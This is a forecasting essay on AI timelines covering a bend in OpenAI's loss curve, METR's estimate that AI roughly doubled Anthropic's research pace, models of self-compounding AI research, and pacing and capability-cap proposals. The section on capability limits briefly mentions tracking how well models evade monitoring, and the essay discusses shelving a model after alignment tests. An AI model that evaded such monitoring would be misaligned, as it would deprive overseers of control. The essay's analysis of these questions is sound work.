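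A rough calculation shows how much the choice of noise matters here. In a random walk, the average rate over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*, so the difference between the rates before and after a break has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T_1} + \frac{1}{T_2}}$$

With about four years before the break and nine months after it, the standard error is 1.26σ. One year with a fall of 0.08 and three with little net change suggest a σ of 0.04 to 0.05, so the observed difference of 0.134 is between two and three standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence if somebody had named February 2026 as the break in advance and if σ came from a long record, but neither is true. The loss did fall quickly in 2026, but nine months of data provide little evidence about whether it will keep falling at that rate.

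Two other datasets could have confirmed the break. The first is the loss curve that Anthropic published on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. oaoage explains that only the slopes are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code.

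The second is the record of what the models can do, in which METR found no matching break. We can check this against Epoch AI's published ECI scores, which are 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 and 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, a rise of about 11 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, a rise of about 16 points a year since February. But the interval for GPT-5.3 Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7, so the later rate could be anything from 10 to 20, and progress may have sped up a little or not at all. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of loss, so the index wouldn't necessarily rise exactly seven times as fast, but a change that large ought to be visible.

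### Why the loss might have bent

#### Measurement

OpenAI's test data are a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. A developer can also lower the loss on code by putting more code into the training mix, without making the model better at anything else. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic lists sensitivity to the training mix and to the test format among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

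The new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 can't have caused a bend in 2026, but it may have hidden earlier progress. When the same text is split into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The slope before 2026 would then be about half again as steep, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one would drop from seven to between four and five. This kind of correction could make the bend much smaller, but it would have to be implausibly large to remove the bend entirely.

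#### Delayed gains

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI released about two years of pretraining progress all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it had fixed the problem, it could apply all the improvements its researchers had found in the meantime and use computing power that had built up. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four, so there was time for this. gw calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

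This explanation accounts for the flat stretch as well as the fall, which none of the others does. It also fits the fact that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from early 2025. The first part of the 2026 fall only took OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a larger model. A backlog at one company would also explain why Anthropic's curve bends less, but not why it seems to bend at all. Something else may have contributed, such as more compute or better methods across the industry.

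#### Better use of output tokens

METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from long answers, which would explain why the capability indexes didn't bend, but not why the loss did. The balance between this skill and skill at predicting text has changed over time in OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models write as much as is useful. From 2024 to 2025, long reasoning could have raised scores while the loss stayed flat. In 2026, better pretraining could have kept scores rising as gains from reasoning slowed.

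That is consistent with o3's large lead over GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. The weak point is that the index could rise at a steady rate only if one source of progress happened to slow down just as the other sped up, and by a similar amount.

#### AI-assisted research

By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the programming and experiments behind new models, and they may have found better pretraining methods sooner than people would have. This possibility matters most to a forecaster, because the effect could grow as the models improve. However, the loss curve offers little evidence for it. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. If AI had already caused one in 2026, he would presumably have said so. Faster research should also show up at any company that uses the tools heavily,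 but Anthropic's bend is the weaker of the two.

### Which data would settle it

The delayed-gains explanation seems the best starting point, with some help from AI quite possible on top. The companies already hold most of the data that could test this:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The bend shrinks or disappears on other texts | Loss per character on several kinds of text, including text older than all the models |
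| Delayed gains | OpenAI's methods improved steadily through 2024 and 2025 | Loss of small models trained with each quarter's best method |
| Better use of output tokens | Scores bend in 2026 when all answers have the same length | Benchmark results with a fixed limit on output |
| AI-assisted research | The fall continues or steepens, and other companies' curves follow | A record of which improvements came from AI, and loss curves from more companies |

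Raschka would like to see the OpenAI chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, they would have used more compute, and the forecast would depend on chips and money. If they had a lower loss for the same compute, better methods or data would be responsible. The chart couldn't show whether people or AI had found those improvements, or whether they were new or a backlog of earlier discoveries. The small models could help with the second question. If methods tested at small scale had improved at an even pace since 2023, the sudden fall in loss would reflect when OpenAI applied them to a large model.

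Waiting will also help. OpenAI's loss was about 0.76 in autumn 2026. If it kept falling at the rate since February, it would be near 0.60 a year later. If a backlog caused the fall, the rate should drop back towards the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.05 a year, and the loss would be near 0.71. These forecasts are so far apart that one or two new models should be enough to tell which is closer, provided OpenAI keeps publishing results on the same test data.

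## Estimating how far AI speeds up AI research

If AI-assisted research caused part of the faster progress in 2026, even the newest trend lines may underestimate future progress, because better models could speed up research further. Once AI does a large share of the work, better models increase the amount of research, which in turn improves the models. A trend line fitted to years when this feedback hardly mattered can't show how strong it will be.

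A trend fitted to recent data already includes the help AI gave researchers during that period. A forecaster who takes the pace of progress since late 2025 and then multiplies it by a speed-up for AI assistance counts that help twice. The trend leaves out only later growth in that help.

### How unautomated work limits the speed-up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster:

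$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, people would still need 10% of the original time, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. Automating 95% raises that limit to twentyfold.

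OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), predicts that the company's researchers will spend more of their effort on the least automatable tasks, which will become the important bottlenecks.

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they can do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to one Anthropic researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas. If trying many ideas can partly replace good judgment about which to try, research can go faster than the law suggests.

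### How compute limits it

Trying more ideas takes chips as well as labour. A common way to combine the two is a Cobb-Douglas formula:

$$E = L^{a} K^{1-a}$$

*E* is research effort, *L* is labour, *K* is compute for experiments, and *a* is the weight of labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips raises effort tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a labour weight of about two thirds for OpenAI, and at that weight the same increase raises effort about 22-fold.

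This formula has no ceiling, so it may overestimate how much AI speeds up research. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, then by Amdahl's law even unlimited labour could only double its pace. No company has had ten or a hundred times as much research labour per chip as before, so past data can't show whether the formula or a model with a ceiling is more accurate at such extremes. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they can compete with experiments for computing power.

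### When progress would speed up by itself

Better methods also get harder to find. In the research equation from the section on efficiency, algorithmic efficiency *A* grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

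$$A^{a\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress therefore keeps speeding up, even with no more chips, if *aλ*/*β* is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, progress slows down because the extra researchers can't make up for how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The estimates for OpenAI (*a* = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95) give 0.64, which is below the threshold. But this calculation counts only the number of AI researchers and leaves out that newer models are also better at research. To reach the threshold with these estimates, a doubling of efficiency would have to triple the value of AI labour instead of doubling it. That seems plausible, and the estimates are rough.

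Progress could also become much faster without reaching the threshold. If research compute kept growing fourfold a year and AI did all the research, the same estimates imply that efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 37-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold with human researchers. For predicting when most capabilities will arrive, how much of the research AI can take over therefore matters more than whether progress would speed up forever on fixed chips.

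### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up research today is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

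Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models in the analysis, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

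METR was able to include models that Anthropic had not released, dating them from when most employees could use them. The public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newer internal models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. Even with them included, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the chart fits quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. A jump won't necessarily happen again, so this reading gives later dates than a doubling of the slope would.

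METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about it. One of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

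Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material.

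METR's estimate is still the best available, partly because Anthropic's own private figure was close to it. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible. The result also surprised some people who had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI research automation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

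### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version.

The first step separates growth in algorithmic efficiency from growth in training compute. Training compute has not been growing faster, so all the extra growth in effective compute must come from efficiency. If efficiency supplied half of the old growth, measured in logarithms, it must now grow three times as fast for total growth to double. If it supplied two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that equal gains on the index represent equal proportional gains in effective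 compute.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that they have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula and that compute for experiments has not sped up. Labour must then rise by a factor of four to nine, which is the square of the speed-up in efficiency growth.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements, while the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. So AI must help more than it did at the start to sustain the new pace. This brings the estimate to about ten, though Cotra says a substantially higher or lower number is plausible.

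The claim of a tenfold labour speed-up is very strong, because it means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since people in large teams get in each other's way. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition and judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

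The answer depends heavily on the starting figure and on the weight of labour. The following table assumes that efficiency supplied half of the old growth and leaves out Cotra's final step:

| How much AI has sped up overall progress | Speed-up in efficiency growth | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, labour weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 2.0× |
| 1.5× | 2× | 4× | 2.8× |
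| 1.8× | 2.6× | 6.8× | 4.2× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 5.2× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 11× |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 thus becomes about 2 to 25. Cotra's tenfold figure is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the larger weight for labour suggests a figure closer to five.

Cotra notes that the figure agrees surprisingly well with informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and cited research showing that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

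### Did reinforcement learning cause the speed-up?

Cotra infers how much AI speeds up research from faster progress, which assumes that AI assistance is the main cause. nostalgebraist doubts this, and suggests that Anthropic got the gain from large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough at the time.

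METR's findings only partly resolve this. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the break, but claims that AI had become the main reason for the faster pace by October 2026. That would make sense if the gain from RL was shrinking while the help from AI grew. But OpenAI's slope stayed steep after 2024, including a period when its agents were still weak, so a steep slope can evidently last without much help from AI. METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the speedup to AI are redacted.

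The lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together also fits nostalgebraist's account, since a company that is catching up speeds up more than the industry does. Forecasters who can't see the redacted evidence should therefore take seriously that AI may account for half of the increase or less. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, the 1.5 row of the table applies, which corresponds to a labour speed-up of about three or four.

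### What happens when researchers hand over tasks

OpenAI has published more of its internal data than Anthropic. In November, a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that OpenAI's agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing code for serving models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

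If success keeps rising at that pace along the usual S-shaped curve, it will reach 90% in early 2028, which matches OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. But two data points are very little to base a curve on. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they choose harder ones as they come to trust the agents, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

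In the six months before OpenAI published its September figures, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, so OpenAI's researchers rarely delegate the work that, according to Amdahl's law, will matter most.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. The company's spending on them has grown quickly since, but Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold. Grendel1209 thinks this counts against METR's conclusion, because similar tools should have sped up OpenAI's research too.

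The number of experiments has stayed level, as we would expect if chips had become the limit, though researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments instead. The rise in code is weaker evidence of how much research has sped up. Anthropic also found an eightfold increase in code per engineer, but its *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

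A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR (2025) ran one with experienced software developers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the 19% is out of date, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls.

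Such studies can also miss a benefit of AI. They measure how long people take to finish tasks they already planned to do, so they leave out experiments that nobody would have tried without AI.

### Whether the speed-up will compound

METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in the past year. If that progress also doubled the pace, and every further two years' worth doubles it again, the next doubling would take 12 months at twice the old pace. The one after that would take six months, then three, and the whole series would add up to two years. No real process can keep doubling like this, but this scenario would bring enormous changes before the end of 2028.

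The result changes completely if each doubling takes more progress than the last:

| Progress needed for each further doubling | Time to the next three doublings |
|---|---|
| The same each time | 12, 6 and 3 months |
| Twice as much each time | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| Four times as much each time | 12, 24 and 48 months |

People who expect rapid compounding think something like the first row is realistic. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence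 within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The best argument for a large speedup is that AI research resembles the fields where AI has advanced fastest, because a program can check whether a new training method lowers the loss. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites progress on checkable tasks as a reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The expected bottlenecks have also been slow to appear. METR looked for them with far better access than any outsider and found none that would obviously stop the acceleration in the next year.

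Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation, a much broader milestone, is 2040. Erdil still expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed by next year.

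One can accept that progress has doubled and still make a good case for a later date. Part of the doubling may be a gain from RL that each company gets only once. The index covers well-specified tasks, but according to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Testing an idea at small scale is easier than finding out whether it works in the largest models, which takes a large training run. As AI takes over the coding, researchers will spend more time choosing experiments and waiting for chips, and chips aren't arriving any faster.

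Full automation would also require AI to do every other job. Even AI that is excellent at improving training methods would need time to collect the data and build the machines.

Both sides can plausibly explain the same evidence. The case for compounding is stronger than it was a year ago, because a doubling of progress is more than most forecasters expected by now. But compounding requires the next doubling to come as easily as the last, and the available data cover only one doubling. Any probability from Erdil's 20% to a little over 50% is easy to defend for an intelligence explosion before 2029.

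### Which measurements would decide between them

The easiest test is to continue METR's chart. According to dprkay, Anthropic's scores are rising by about 29 points a year. If the gain happened only once, the scores should rise by about another 29 points by late 2027. If the pace doubles again halfway through the year, they should rise by about 43. That difference is large enough to see, provided the index includes unreleased models and Anthropic adds harder tests, since METR warns that the current ones are increasingly saturated.

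A faster rise wouldn't show that AI caused it. To find out, a company could randomly assign some research teams to use last year's models for a month, then compare how much compute their new training methods saved with what other teams' methods saved. This would measure how much AI helps without relying on staff opinions. The company could also vary how many chips each team gets, to measure how much extra labour helps when chips are scarce. These experiments would slow the company's progress somewhat, but they would replace the two weakest assumptions in Cotra's calculation with data.

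Measuring how much progress each further doubling requires will take longer, because it requires comparing at least two doublings. In the meantime, companies could publish how much more efficient their methods became each quarter, along with the AI labour and experimental compute they used. Compounding becomes more likely if the same gain takes only slightly more effort each time, but if it takes several times as much, even very capable AI researchers will need more chips to keep up the pace.

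Researchers' time records would show which tasks limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose agents do 80% of the work by the end of 2027, but people still spend as many hours as before deciding what to try and judging the results. Those hours would then limit the pace of research, and a higher success rate on coding tasks would barely change the forecast. If agents also start to choose experiments well enough that researchers stop checking their choices, the main argument for a later date will be much weaker.

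## Allowing for discoveries, political decisions and shocks

A company could measure exactly how much AI speeds up its research and still misjudge when a capability will arrive, because the capability may need a method nobody has found, or a government may forbid the training run that would produce it. A curve fitted to past data accounts for such events only to the extent that similar ones happened during the years it covers.

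### Whether current methods are enough

People who think AI still lacks something important usually name continual learning (getting better at a job by doing it), reliable judgment or physical skill. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and training it further on new experience tends to damage what it learned earlier. Developers let models keep notes instead, but notes can't teach some skills, such as riding a bicycle. Judgment is hard to reward in training, and there is so little recorded data for robots that they may need to learn from far fewer examples than language models do.

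In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This shows that a gap exists, but not whether closing it will take a new idea.

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, which is equivalent to better prediction, and that most other methods only make use of the result. On this view, more pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) should supply most of what is missing. The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* covers how researchers are extending RL to longer tasks whose results are harder to check. Bob McGrew, a former head of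 research at OpenAI, went further in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, where he listed the three breakthroughs as Transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning.

The record since then partly supports both sides. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching a limit, and McGrew expected diminishing returns from it that year. OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell quickly in 2026, so any limit was temporary. But most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning models, which needed a training method that GPT-4 didn't have, so any 2023 forecast that larger models alone would be enough was wrong about those years.

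A 50% chance that continual learning needs a new method seems reasonable. Better memory software greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so ordinary engineering can replace at least some continual learning. The case for a missing method is stronger for physical skill, where there is no comparable result.

### Counting past discoveries

If major changes of method arrive independently and at a steady rate, and there were *k* of them in the past *T* years, the chance of at least one in the next τ years is

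$$P = 1 - e^{-k\tau/T}$$

One plausible list of discoveries in the nine years to 2026 has four entries: the Transformer in 2017, pretraining on the scale of GPT-3 in 2020, the training on human feedback that led to ChatGPT in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. That is an average of 0.44 a year, or 0.89 in two years, which gives a 59% chance of at least one more by the end of 2028.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as major:

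| What counts | Changes in nine years | Chance of at least one in two years |
|---|---|---|
| The Transformer and reasoning models | 2 | 36% |
| McGrew's three | 3 | 49% |
| Those three and training on human feedback | 4 | 59% |
| Those four and four smaller ones, such as the Chinchilla rule | 8 | 83% |

Starting the count with the Transformer also guarantees that it includes at least one event. Leaving the Transformer out reduces the list from four events to three and the chance to 49%. Even if people agree on the list, four events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. A 90% interval for the rate gives a chance between 26% and 87%.

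A forecast usually depends on a particular discovery. If one major change in four would solve continual learning, the chance of such a change within two years is only 20%. Combined with the even chance that no new method is needed, this gives a 60% chance that a missing method won't be holding continual learning back at the end of 2028. If AI doubled the rate of discovery, these chances would rise to 36% and 68%.

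Many discoveries shouldn't get a separate allowance, because the trend already includes them. For example, the faster slope that Epoch AI found from 2024 onwards already includes the effect of reasoning models. Extending the slope since 2019 assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before, so adding a bonus for the next one would count it twice. A separate allowance makes sense for abilities that current methods can't produce, since those have no trend to extend.

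Outsiders may also learn of a discovery only from its effect on scores. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two months, which put it about six months ahead of the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret.

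Companies sometimes hint at such unpublished work in their statements. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He had probably seen results that outsiders hadn't, and OpenAI's loss did fall quickly that year. But he was also helping to launch a product, so a forecaster should move the date only slightly in response to such a remark.

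### When the event has never happened

Counting doesn't work for something that has never happened, because it gives a rate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by treating every possible yearly probability, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. After *n* years without success, the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of success within *m* years is

$$P = \frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

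Since about 1989, researchers have studied how neural networks forget old skills while learning new ones. After 37 years without a full solution, the rule gives a 5% chance of finding one in the next two years. The count could also start in 2022, when language models became good enough for companies to care about the problem. With only four years without a full solution, the chance is 29%. Both starting years are defensible, and the choice between them changes the estimate almost sixfold.

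Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, applied a modified version of the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying, which would have been absurd for AGI in 1956, when the research field began. Davidson instead chose a small first-year probability *p*, based on how often people achieve comparably ambitious research goals. The chance of success within *m* years then becomes

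$$P = \frac{m}{(1/p - 1) + n + m}$$

With a *p* of 1/300 and a start in 1956, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 2.6%. Moving the start to 2012, when deep learning took off, raises it only to 3.1% if *p* stays the same. But people choose 2012 because they think the goal became realistic only then, so they should also choose a higher *p*. With a *p* of 1/30 and a start in 2012, the chance is 19%.

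Davidson also tried measuring attempts by research effort or computing power instead of years, and arrived at a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036. The choice matters a lot when effort is growing quickly. If effort doubles every two years, the next two years will contain as much research as all the years before them, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 50%, compared with 5% when counting years since 1989. The starting year then matters much less, because the early years contain so little of the effort. Measuring by effort assumes that an hour of work is as likely to succeed now as it was in 1989.

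Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI already was to the goal, so these numbers are only a starting point, most useful when a forecaster has no better evidence. For example, anyone who gives a missing discovery a 95% chance of arriving within two years should be able to explain why this problem is so much easier than the history suggests.

### Agreements to slow down

Companies and governments can also deliberately change when AI capabilities arrive. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would seek coordination with China. Amodei doesn't want to halt training but thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability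 would greatly reduce the risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Anthropic's own first step was much smaller. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. It may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

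The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before the dangerous point. Six waits add up to 84 days, but they would delay progress by less than that, because people and older models keep working during each wait. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, a 14-day wait delays progress by just over two days, and six of them delay it by two weeks. Six 90-day waits would delay it by about three months. The single six-week postponement could therefore delay capabilities more than all six 14-day waits, unless Anthropic uses the time to improve its training methods.

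OpenAI's proposal is a limit on capability itself. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would be hard to define:

- It misses progress from RL. A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable (凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)). Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.
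- Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to the limit.
- Companies could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe.

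Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, but warn that it would create an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap stopped companies from using them in the largest models, and progress could jump once the cap ended. If a cap lasted through 2027, a capability expected in January 2027 might arrive in spring 2028, after companies had time for a new training run. A capability expected in 2030 might arrive almost on time. A forecaster therefore shouldn't add the full length of a temporary cap to every later date.

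A law that limits one kind of training may delay a capability only until companies can reach it with another kind. Caputo noted that AI laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that better models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning to improve them.

### The White House accord and other decisions

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such commitments may delay a release while auditors finish their work, but they give companies little reason to train less capable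 models. This could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has also linked the idea of common limits to the companies' promise under the accord to develop safety standards.

A company's own tests can delay a release too. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing its alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The model already existed, so shelving it didn't change when AI first had the model's abilities. The decision matters only for forecasts of public release, which should allow for more like it, especially if models become harder to align.

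Export controls on chips mostly change who gets a capability first. Amodei wants the United States to maintain them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports, including a Chip Security bill. If the controls work, they delay Chinese companies, but they have little effect on when any company first reaches a milestone, as long as the leading company is American.

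No one can predict these decisions well, so it helps to make the forecast conditional on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a timeline would change under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. A forecaster could give one date under present rules and another under a one-year cap, then estimate the chance of the cap separately. Readers who disagree about the politics could still use both dates.

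### A fall in investment or a war

Something like 25% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that investment in AI will fall enough in the next five years to affect the trend. This lies between two base rates. AI research has had two long funding slumps since 1956, in the 1970s and around 1990, which implies a 13% chance of another starting in the next five years. The United States has had ten recessions over the same period, which implies a 51% chance of at least one. A recession need not reduce spending on AI, but those building AI today depend on borrowing much more than the researchers of the 1970s did.

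The effect on capabilities would come late. Builders would probably finish most sites already well under way, so a fall in 2027 would mainly reduce the compute available from 2029. Use could even grow faster for a while if owners of half-empty data centers cut their prices.

A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, would slow AI progress much sooner. The world's AI compute has been growing about threefold a year. If chip deliveries stopped, after one year the world would have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years a ninth. Existing chips would keep working, and better methods could still raise effective compute perhaps two- or threefold a year, compared with 15-fold normally. At that rate, a two-year stop would delay capabilities by about 14 to 18 months. Companies could shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers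 to training, so ordinary users would probably suffer first.

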